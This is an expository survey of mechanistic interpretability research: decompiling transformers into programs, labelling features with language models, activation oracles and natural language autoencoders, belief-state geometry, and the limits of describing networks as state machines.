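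Researchers can also avoid decompilation by choosing a network that converts directly into code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced this approach in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They modified the transformer so that software can turn it into a readable, discrete program after ordinary training by gradient descent.

Huang and colleagues mention two later designs of this kind, the adaptive transformer programs of Lai-Dang and colleagues (2025) and the Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues (2026). Such designs can use discrete values and attention weights, and can store the outputs of attention heads separately instead of adding them together. If two heads output 2 and 3, an ordinary transformer adds 5 to the residual stream, and the reader has to work out where the 5 came from. Storing the outputs separately keeps 2 and 3 as two variables.

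These networks can be reliably translated into programs, but the programs may not be short. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) notes that the 2023 design has difficulty with long inputs and with learning concise programs. Like networks with very few connections, these networks help us understand ordinary transformers only if both learn the same algorithms.

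### Large language models

Bakalova (2026), in a post with the same title as the paper, claims to decompile only small models trained on simple tasks. No one in this line of work claims to have decompiled a large language model. The method also requires GPT-2's older way of encoding positions, which most current language models have replaced.

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training text involves so many skills and facts. They suggest that language models may instead contain short programs for particular tasks. Their best evidence is the program they extracted for copying a list of numbers with no repeats. Its first step records, at each position, the symbol just before it. Its second step finds the position whose recorded symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol at that position. When copying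 the list 7 2 9, the program writes 2, then finds the 9, which has 2 recorded at its position, and writes 9. Other researchers had already found attention heads that do this in language models and named them induction heads.

Induction heads show that one such program exists in language models, but finding more would require separating each from everything else the model does. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the exact D-RASP translation would have more than 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out every line, but it can produce a readable program only if the task needs very few of those lines.

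## Whether names matter more than notation

The three-line program for finding the most frequent character has variables called *token* and *a1*. The name *token* helps the reader, but someone still has to work out that *a1* holds each symbol's share of the string. Some of the clarity that people credit to a notation may therefore come from the names written in it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that nearly all of it does. His example is a causal diagram of the kind used by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. As a formula, the diagram is

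P(season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(rain | season) · P(wet | sprinkler, rain) · P(slippery | wet)

where P(rain | season) is the probability of rain in a given season. With letters in place of the words, it becomes

P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A) · P(D | B, C) · P(E | D)

If letters replace the variable names in a formula about a pavement, every calculation gives the same result, but nobody could tell what the formula is about. The same letters could stand for the season, room temperature, exercise, sleep quality and the next day's productivity.

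Wentworth accepts that the diagram is useful, but says it doesn't solve the problem of connecting its parts to the world, which in his view is exactly what interpretability is about. Finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees is progress because we then know what the neuron stands for. Naming a variable "tree" in a logical model doesn't make it track trees, and checking whether it does is no easier than checking a neuron. He adds that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their unnamed parts make our ignorance obvious, while a name like "sprinkler" hides it.

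A reader can still get some understanding from the version with letters. Suppose B and C each have an independent 30% chance of happening in a given season, and either one always causes D. Someone who learns that D happened should give C a probability of 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. If they then learn that B happened too, the probability of C falls back to 30%. A reader can predict this without knowing what any letter means, and prediction is a large part of what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding. But the reader can't use the prediction for anything outside the formula, such as deciding whether to turn off the sprinkler.

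### Replies to Wentworth

Some commenters thought the title went too far. One imagined a problem that takes 5,000 unnamed parameters to solve with deep learning and 5 with a probabilistic program. The program would obviously be easier to interpret, but nobody could interpret either if the counts were a quadrillion and a trillion. Even if we call the parity machine's states q1 and q2 instead of Even and Odd, the machine is small enough that a reader can work out what they mean from its four transition rules.

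Another reply was that if researchers found a neural network running a known algorithm for probabilistic inference on an enormous diagram like Pearl's, this would be great progress even if they couldn't interpret the diagram. People who build such a system directly know the algorithm from the start. One response was that this is partly right, but that the diagram alone has much the same structure as a neural network, so the advantage comes from knowing the algorithm that runs on it.

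A commenter who works on probabilistic programming gave three examples of large systems that are both useful and readable: the Unity game engine; Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Each may be too complex for one person to understand completely, but the commenter considers them far more interpretable than trained networks. People designed these systems, though, and the commenter admitted that software for generating such programs automatically is at an early stage. A sceptic replied that a learned model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than today's small examples. It would cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to the intuitions of a great mathematician, and the sceptic said nobody knows how to label all of that in English.

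The simulators are good evidence that a large system can be understandable. They are weaker evidence for their notation, because the engineers named the parts as they wrote them, and the same code with random variable names would be hard to understand. Wentworth's argument therefore holds for systems that learn their own parts, since no notation supplies names for parts that training created. His critics are right that the notation affects how many names a reader needs and how hard they are to recover. The names in a trained network still have to be found and checked, and with millions of features, machines do most of that work.

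### Labels written by a language model

In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure for describing neurons in words. As *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains, researchers run a large collection of text through a network and collect the passages on which a neuron is most active. They give these passages, along with the neuron's activation on each token, to a larger language model, which writes a description. Later researchers applied the same procedure to features from sparse autoencoders.

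To score a description, a language model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A wrong label can score well if the cases it gets wrong are rare. Suppose a feature responds equally to "coffee" and "coffin" and to nothing else, and a sample of 1,000 tokens contains 30 occurrences of "coffee" and one of "coffin". The label "coffee" misses only the one "coffin", so the correlation is 0.98. If the sample had 30 of each word, the correlation would be 0.70.

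Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that was automatically labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", including the one in "coffin". They had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The original model used the word "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it used words like "casket". The feature's effect was consistent with the token that activated it, so only the label was wrong.

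Another feature in the same model, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", matched its label much better. It was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. The two labels are nearly interchangeable, so a reader could not tell from them which one to trust. The researchers also found a feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that responded to exposure in photography. They chose their examples by hand and did not estimate how often labels fail.

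Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed WeightLens, which labels a transcoder's features from their weights, without needing a language model to write the labels. It multiplies a feature's input weights by the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, and picks out tokens with unusually high results. It also takes tokens from earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one. It then runs these candidates through the network, and the label is the list of those that activate the feature. Such a list might have contained "coff" where the language model wrote "coffee".

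WeightLens found labels for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It can't describe features that depend on context. Where it failed, labels that language models wrote from activations were also poor.

The researchers used a language model to judge labels by four criteria:

- Clarity: can someone use the label to write text that activates the feature?
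- Responsiveness: is the feature more active on such text than on random text?
- Purity: is the feature mostly inactive on text that doesn't fit the label?
- Faithfulness: does changing the feature change the network's output as the label suggests?

For a feature that responds to "coff", the label "References to coffee" would score well on clarity and responsiveness, because any text about coffee contains "coff". Only purity could reveal the problem, and only if the sample included a word like "coffins". On Gemma, WeightLens generally did better than activation-based labels on clarity and responsiveness but worse on purity. Faithfulness was low for every method. The researchers suspect that changing one transcoder feature has little effect because the network is redundant.

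For features that depend on context, CircuitLens traces back through the attention heads to find the earlier words that activated a feature, and records which output words the feature promoted. It then shows a language model only those words. One feature in Gemma is active on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to make the model write phrases like "the basis of", which a label based only on where the feature is active would miss.

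### Translating activations into sentences

Other systems describe a network's activations directly, without first dividing them into features. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) replace some of the tokens in the oracle's prompt with the activations, then add a question in ordinary language. They train the oracle on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the words before or after an activation, then test it on other tasks, such as finding a word that a model has learned to hide.

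Researchers can check an oracle's answer this way only if they already know the right one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles, which confidently made things up. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle explained that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which was irrelevant. A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers ask whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible.

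*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether it is right, as with ordinary language models. An oracle's failure to name a concept is also hard to interpret, because the concept may still be present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and examines fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts.

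Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a text z, and the second tries to reconstruct h from z alone. Training minimises the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction. The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

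FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their systems reached 0.6–0.8.

This objective does not require the text to make sense to people. In early experiments, some systems produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers solved this by first training both models on summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. To check for hidden codes, they reworded the texts or translated them into French before reconstruction. Accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the meaning rather than the exact wording.

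The researchers also tested the texts by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text describing its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but the change worked only about half the time.

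The texts have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the texts repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

But many individual statements were false. On a passage about Korean historical records, the system named a source that the passage didn't mention. Errors like this are easy to miss because they fit the topic. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false. Statements that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the passage, but statements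 about what the model believes can't be checked this way.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether good reconstruction requires true statements. The researchers trained one system on Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another using summaries in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false. The fraction of variance explained was 0.70 for the first system and 0.68 for the second, although 99.3% of the second system's statements were false or implausible. Given a passage about strength training, for example, the second system wrote about a book on exercise. Only 7.6% of the normal system's statements were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% before the reconstruction training began.

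Wentworth's point applies here too. The second language model can use words that vary consistently with the activations even if they are false, just as the causal formula works with any letters used consistently. But part of the result may simply come from correct information about the last token. Both systems usually quoted that token correctly, and a system trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the token, still reached 0.67. The experiment also used a small, older model and little training data. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 did better, though only 24% of its statements about details were plausible, compared with 64% of those about general themes.

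### Words a model is ready to say

Instead of training a second model to write sentences, researchers can look for the words that an activation makes its own model more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream affects the last layer at the same position and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ, which they use to turn an activation h_ℓ into a score for every token:

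lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn the last layer's output into token scores, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so works less well in earlier layers.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the highest-scoring words in the middle layers include "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that this word matters, the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5.

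These words describe only a small part of the model's activity. In any layer, the few strongly active words account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but this part has a large influence on what the model can report. The researchers split the model's full representation of each of a range of concepts into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. They then used each part to try to replace an item the model had chosen, for instance soccer with rugby. The part expressible in words brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. The remainder did so in only 5%, although it contained about 93% of the variance.

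A readout can be correct and still suggest a wrong explanation. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" scored highly whatever the researchers asked. After they replaced the "Spanish" representation with the "French" one, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The experiment shows that the "Spanish" representation didn't make the model write in Spanish, though someone who saw it in the readout might reasonably conclude that it did. The researchers suggest that models can carry out routine tasks without using the representations they can put into words, and they warn that the lens might also miss a well-practised harmful behaviour for this reason.

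Some readouts make no sense to people, and the basic lens can name only concepts that have a single token. For example, it shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to phrases and tests the extended method on sentences with a missing word. The model needs a particular unstated concept to fill each gap, so researchers know in advance what a correct readout should contain.

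Longer names would still not show how the concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how the model relates them. In this example, the reader supplies the connection that spiders have eight legs.

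## What a description in states and steps leaves out

A description in states and steps, such as a state machine or a program, specifies what a network holds in memory at each moment. Unlike a list of concepts, it also gives the rule that determines what the network holds next. Such a description always simplifies, and four things can get lost.

A description in states and steps loses precision when it rounds continuous activations into a few states. If it presents parallel work as a sequence, it also hides that the work happens at the same time. For example, the description "Haiku works out the state from 'Dallas' and then names its capital" omits a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that is active at the same time. A description may also leave out where and with what geometry the network stores a value, and how much other values interfere with it. It may also be wrong about inputs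 that nobody studied.

### A network that counts by halving

A network could hold a single number, h, which starts at 1, halves at every "a" and doubles at every "b". If "a" is an opening bracket and "b" a closing one, h encodes the nesting depth d as h = 1/2ᵈ. After "a a b", for instance, h is 0.5 and the depth is 1.

Suppose a researcher doesn't know this rule, records h on many strings and cuts its range at 0.75 and 0.375. This gives three states:

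| Depth | h | State | h after "b" | State after "b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | High | 2 | High |
| 1 | 0.5 | Middle | 1 | High |
| 2 | 0.25 | Low | 0.5 | Middle |
| 3 | 0.125 | Low | 0.25 | Low |

Depths 2 and 3 both belong to the state Low, but "b" leads from one to Middle and from the other back to Low. A researcher who sees only the states has to conclude that the next state is partly random. They might report that Low leads to Middle 70% of the time, but this figure would describe their sample of strings, not the network.

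Another cut at 0.1875 separates depth 2 from depth 3, but depths 3 and 4 still share a state. In general, a machine with n cuts is correct as long as the depth never exceeds n. Adding states can therefore make the description correct up to any chosen depth, but never for all depths at once. The extra states also make the regularity harder to see, since a machine for depths 0 to 20 has 40 transitions and the reader has to notice that they all follow from "halve" and "double".

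A state machine doesn't show how a network encodes depth, however many states it has. A network that stored the depth as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding 1 for "a" and subtracting 1 for "b", would have the same state machine as the halving network. But the two networks would respond differently to a small disturbance. Adding 0.1 to the plain count leaves it closest to the correct depth. In the halving network, adding 0.1 at depth 4 changes h from 0.0625 to 0.1625, which is closest to 0.125, the value for depth 3.

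On a real computer, even h has a limited number of values. In the standard 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the 150th unclosed "a" turns h into 0, and h then stays at 0 however many times it is doubled. A state machine with a few hundred states could describe the network completely, including this failure, which the shorter rule "halve and double" omits.

### Kolen's objection

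In the bracket example, adding states at least solves the problem up to a known depth. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) showed that adding states doesn't always achieve this. The paper starts from automata theory, where two conditions of a system are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Methods that group similar activations ignore this definition, and similar activations can lead to different outputs later.

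One of his examples is a system with no input. It holds a number x between 0 and 1, and at every step it doubles x and drops the whole-number part. An observer writes down A if x is in the lowest third of the range, B if it is in the middle third and C if it is in the highest.

- From 0.1, the system goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and the observer writes A A B C B.
- From 0.3, it goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the observer writes A B A B C.

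The first A is followed by A in one case and by B in the other. B and C also have two possible successors each. Someone who sees only the letters would describe a three-state machine that moves at random, although nothing in the system is random.

Narrower intervals only postpone the problem. The distance between two nearby numbers doubles at each step, so ten steps multiply it by 1,024. Making the intervals a thousand times narrower therefore gives the observer only about ten more steps of correct prediction.

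Neural networks can be sensitive to initial conditions, meaning that small differences in their starting states can grow into large ones. Kolen ran a recurrent network with three units from 1,000 starting points, all inside a ball of radius 0.01. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step. By the fiftieth, the points had spread over the full range of states that the network visits. Kolen presented this network as an illustration, not as one trained to recognise a language, so the result doesn't show how common such sensitivity is.

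Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who trains a network only to find a state machine and then discards the network. The engineer needs a machine that does the task, whether or not it resembles the network.

### The observers' paradox

The choice of measurement can change what kind of machine a system appears to be. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" if the dot is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left. With ten looks per turn, the record alternates between five r's and five l's. With eleven, some runs have six letters.

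Now suppose the observer collects records from many wheels that turn at different speeds. Each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of the same length, give or take one. As with balanced brackets, no finite state machine can check this rule for runs of every length. The records that follow the rule form what computer scientists call a context-free language.

If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records contain three runs of matching length. This pattern belongs to a higher class, the context-sensitive languages, which require a more powerful machine. But the wheels are the same as before, and none of them has a memory for counting letters. The runs match because the dot takes equal time to cross equal angles. Kolen and Pollack conclude that computational complexity depends on the observer's measurements as well as on the physical system itself.

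The paradox is less of a problem for a network's outputs, because nobody decides afterwards what counts as an output token. Weiss and colleagues avoided some of the difficulty by building their state machines from the network's answers. But the paradox fully applies to internal states, because researchers choose which activations to record and where to draw the boundaries between states.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had taken a milder view in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He held that symbols and rules describe a network approximately, as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. The exact laws apply to the activations of many units, and the rules are accurate only under some conditions. On this view, a state machine can be a valid approximation of a network, but its users should expect exceptions and try to find out when they occur.

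### Belief states

Some of the best evidence on trained transformers comes from models that predict sequences with a known hidden structure. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates such a structure with a process that outputs a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, over and over. The process has three hidden states, one for each place in the pattern.

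Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know the current state, so they have to keep a probability for each. This list of probabilities, η, is called a belief state. Each new token x changes it to

η′ = η·T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η·T⁽ˣ⁾·**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of producing x and moving from each state to each other state. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is a sum, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

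After reading "01", the observer knows that the next digit is the random one, because no other part of the pattern contains a 0 followed by a 1. After "10", the last digit is equally likely to have been the random one or the fixed 0. The next digit has an even chance of being 0 or 1 after either text. But the digit after that is always 0 if the text was "01", and it is 1 three times out of four if the text was "10". A description that sorts texts only by the model's prediction of the next digit would put "01" and "10" into one state and get the later digit wrong.

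Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep such cases apart. They trained one on a process that produces two random bits followed by their XOR, for which an ideal observer needs 36 belief states. Many of these give the same probabilities for the next token. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the belief states. Distances between the mapped activations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

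For this process, a list of 36 states would capture everything about what the transformer should predict, but not where the transformer keeps the states. No single layer contained the complete pattern, and the researchers found it only by combining all the layers. This doesn't affect predictions about unaltered runs, but it matters to anyone who wants to change the state, since editing one layer would probably leave part of it in place. The list also leaves out how the states are encoded, which the task doesn't determine. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, and the same 36 states describe both transformers.

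Another process, Mess3, also has three hidden states, but an observer's beliefs about them can take infinitely many values. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues found this fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the transformer's 64-dimensional activations. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts and refitted the map from activations to beliefs, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the fitting procedure hadn't created the fractal.

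Here, recording only the most likely of the three states, instead of the probability of each, changes the predictions. Suppose each state produces its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. If the states have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first state's letter has a probability of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.54. Treating the first state as certain would give 0.85.

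A finer list would do much better. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that texts with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions about the future. The probability of any continuation is a weighted sum of the beliefs, with weights between 0 and 1. If the beliefs change from (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) to (0.61, 0.20, 0.19), no continuation can become more or less likely by more than one percentage point, however long it is. This is the reverse of Kolen's doubling example, in which a tiny difference eventually changes everything. (A machine that rounds again after every token could still accumulate errors.)

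Shai and colleagues read these patterns from the activations but, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes, didn't test whether the directions they found affect the output, so the network may contain this information without using it.

### Belief states in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six language models trained in the ordinary way. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, chosen so that the models would learn to predict them well. A linear map recovered the belief states from the activations with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions with those from a different sequence. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions generally fit the new beliefs. Inserting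 random beliefs had no such effect.

A state machine chosen to match only a model's outputs can be too simple, because it leaves out information that the model carries. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. Such a rule is easy to write as a state machine with one state for each recent string (81 states for a memory of four letters and an alphabet of three). But in most cases, decoders trained on the models' activations predicted the next letter better than the models themselves did, so the models carry information that their outputs only partly reflect.

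It isn't clear whether this omission changes any prediction. Balcells and colleagues altered a belief without changing the probabilities for the next letter, and they detected the alteration in later layers. They didn't establish that it affected predictions of later letters.

The evidence is even weaker for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for similar shapes in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which found 13 main candidates. Reading the activations and changing them gave consistent results for only one candidate, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

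### A count stored on a curve

Language models also count characters, which they need to do when they continue text with lines of fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line. In one example, lines have up to 50 characters, and the next word is the name of the element "with atomic number 13, also called". The line already has 42 characters, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop needs ten more, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the answer is "tin", which fits, so the model writes it on the same line.

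We can describe how the model breaks lines in states and steps: it counts the characters in the line, subtracts the count from the line width, and starts a new line if the next word doesn't fit in the remaining space. Gurnee and colleagues found representations of all these quantities, so the description is accurate, though incomplete.

A description in states and steps leaves out how the model encodes the count. The average activations for counts of 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear formula can still predict the count from the activations very well (R² = 0.985), which might wrongly suggest that the model stores the count as one number that grows along a line. Ten features divide up the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases.

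Treating the ten features as ten states would lose too much precision. A reader who knows only that a line has between 35 and 55 characters can't tell whether a word fits within a 50-character limit. The model's count is more precise because two or three neighbouring features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate a point between them.

The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. If an attention head's queries and keys were single numbers, their product would grow with the count (42 × 50 = 2,100 and 49 × 50 = 2,450) without peaking near the line width of 50. The result can peak if each count and each width is instead a point on a circle, at an angle of that many degrees. Multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results then gives the cosine of the difference between the angles, which is largest when count and width are equal. Rotating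 the counts forward by 5 degrees moves the peak to five characters before the end of the line. Some of Haiku's attention heads perform a similar rotation, in more dimensions, and so respond when the end of the line is near.

A sequence of steps also doesn't show that many parts work in parallel. Several of these heads operate at the same time, each peaking at a different distance from the end. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the summed outputs of three heads distinguish all the distances that matter. The count also comes from several heads. In the first layer, each head's contribution lies roughly along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the contributions are added together. Removing one head should therefore blur some distances more than others, though someone who pictures a single counting step might expect one part of the model to hold the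 count.

On most ordinary lines, these omissions don't change the prediction, because the next word either clearly fits or clearly doesn't. They matter in close cases. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count from early activations, the typical error was about five characters. A reader who assumes the model counts exactly will therefore be too confident about words that barely fit.

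The encoding matters more for editing the model. The researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter the model's decision about the line break. A reader can work out from the steps how a different count should affect that decision, but needs to know the geometry to put that count into the model.

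The shape alone may not be very useful, though. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares ways of training a model to break lines. The error was 7.9 characters with a plain count as the training signal, 7.3 with an idealised helix, and 4.6 with training on the task itself.

Inserting "@@" into the text made the model's prediction go wrong in a way that the steps don't explain. The line length stayed the same, so the model should still have started a new line, but the insertion substantially reduced the probability of a line break from its original 0.79. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count, and some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@". Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were related to code.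 The geometry wouldn't have revealed this weakness either. The researchers found it by examining what the same heads do in other kinds of text.

### When leaving out detail is harmless

A description that left nothing out would be as hard to read as the weights. Supporters of states and steps can therefore reply that an explanation should omit detail, and that critics need to show that the missing detail matters. The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise condition for when it doesn't matter. According to *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), which cites Geiger and colleagues (2021), the theory is about whether the variables in a network respond to interventions in the same way as those of a higher-level model.

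To apply it, we need a translation, τ, from the network's activations to the values in the description. We also need to say which changes to the network we allow, and which change to the description corresponds to each. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every allowed change,

τ(result of changing the network) = result of making the matching change in the description

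For the halving network, the translation is d = −log₂ h, and the description is "add 1 to the depth for *a*, subtract 1 for *b*". Suppose we interrupt the network after one "a", when h is 0.5, and set h to 0.125. At the next "b", h doubles to 0.25, which translates to a depth of 2. In the description, the matching change raises the depth from 1 to 3, and "b" lowers it to 2. The two agree, as they would for any other whole depth that the number format can hold. The description leaves out the halving and doubling, but someone who only wants to know how changes in depth affect later depths doesn't need them.

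The machine with three states fails the same test. Setting h to either 0.25 or 0.125 puts the machine in Low, but a "b" then leads to Middle from 0.25 and to Low from 0.125, so any fixed rule for Low gets one of them wrong. If we allow only strings and changes with depths up to 2, the rule that a "b" leads from Low to Middle is always right, and the machine passes. A description can therefore be a causal abstraction over one range but not over a wider one.

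Whether a description passes depends largely on which changes we allow. If we set h to 0.3, the depth is about 1.74, which has no meaning in a description of brackets. We can reasonably exclude such values if the network never produces them, but if we exclude too many, almost any description can pass.

Trained networks rarely match a description exactly, so researchers measure how far they differ from it. X trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols, then sorted their activations into four clusters. To test whether the clusters worked as states, X replaced the activation on one text with the activation from another. If they did, an activation from the same cluster should change the output little, and one from a different cluster should change it a lot.

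| How clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state | KL divergence after a swap within a cluster | KL divergence after a swap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Moderately | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hardly at all | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The four states are a useful approximation in the first case but not in the last. There, putting the network into the wrong state gave almost the same output as putting it into the right one, and the clusters were no better than random labels at showing how the process moves between states. Yet every transformer predicted almost as well as theoretically possible, so a network can predict a four-state process nearly perfectly without having four recognisable states of its own. X suggests that these networks may represent the possibilities more smoothly. The failure has little effect on next-symbol predictions, however, because the hidden state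 in this process hardly affects which symbol comes next.

X's results also show why interventions are necessary. In the clearest case, the movements between clusters matched the true process well (KL divergence 0.114). But clusters from an untrained transformer matched it almost as well (0.120), so the match wasn't evidence that training had produced the states. X also used only two-layer networks and specified the number of states for the clustering algorithm. More than one description might pass every test.

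### Tests for a harmful loss

A description of a network leaves out something relevant if it doesn't mention something that the network's errors depend on. Suppose training had left the halving network slightly wrong, so that "a" multiplies h by 0.49 instead of 0.5. Each pair "ab" then multiplies h by 0.98. After 15 pairs, h is about 0.74, which is below the boundary at 0.75, and the three-state machine would report one open bracket when there are none. This error occurs in a long string that never goes deeper than one, but someone who thinks of the network as tracking depth would look for errors in deeply nested strings.

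Kolen's definition of a state suggests another test, in which researchers take two texts that the description assigns to the same state, continue both in the same way, and compare the network's outputs over many steps. The texts "01" and "10" from the repeating process would pass a comparison of the next prediction but fail a comparison of the one after. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites research that used measures based on the same principle and found that models can pass the usual tests of a world model while their internal state is incoherent.

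Edits are most informative when researchers know what the right result would be. *Pretty Linear Liars* recommends the Mess3 process because the correct output for any belief can be calculated exactly. Edits can also reveal parallel computation that a description in steps leaves out. When Balcells and colleagues changed the beliefs in early layers, later layers of most of the models seemed to undo the change and restore the original prediction. If each state depended only on the one before, the change should have carried through to the end. Presumably, the original information was still present elsewhere in the activations.

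Two descriptions can agree on every input seen so far and still differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the halving network accepts a string as balanced if h is 1 at the end. On strings in which no bracket closes before it opens, this gives the same result as checking the nesting. But on "ba", h rises to 2 and returns to 1, so the network accepts a string that any correct bracket checker would reject. Random strings would expose the difference almost immediately, but no amount of testing on well-formed code would reveal it.

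## Whether one network has several correct descriptions

The string "ba" is enough to distinguish the halving network from a proper bracket checker. Choosing between two descriptions is harder when they predict the same output for every input and disagree only about how the network computes it. If both also pass the tests researchers apply to a network's inner workings, we can't use readability to choose between them, because a false description can be just as easy to read as a true one.

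A network with four hidden units can show the problem:

- p = max(0, a − b)
- q = max(0, b − a)
- h1 = max(0, a + b)
- h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

The output is p + q + h1 − 2·h2, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. For inputs of 0 and 1, the output is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the network computes XOR.

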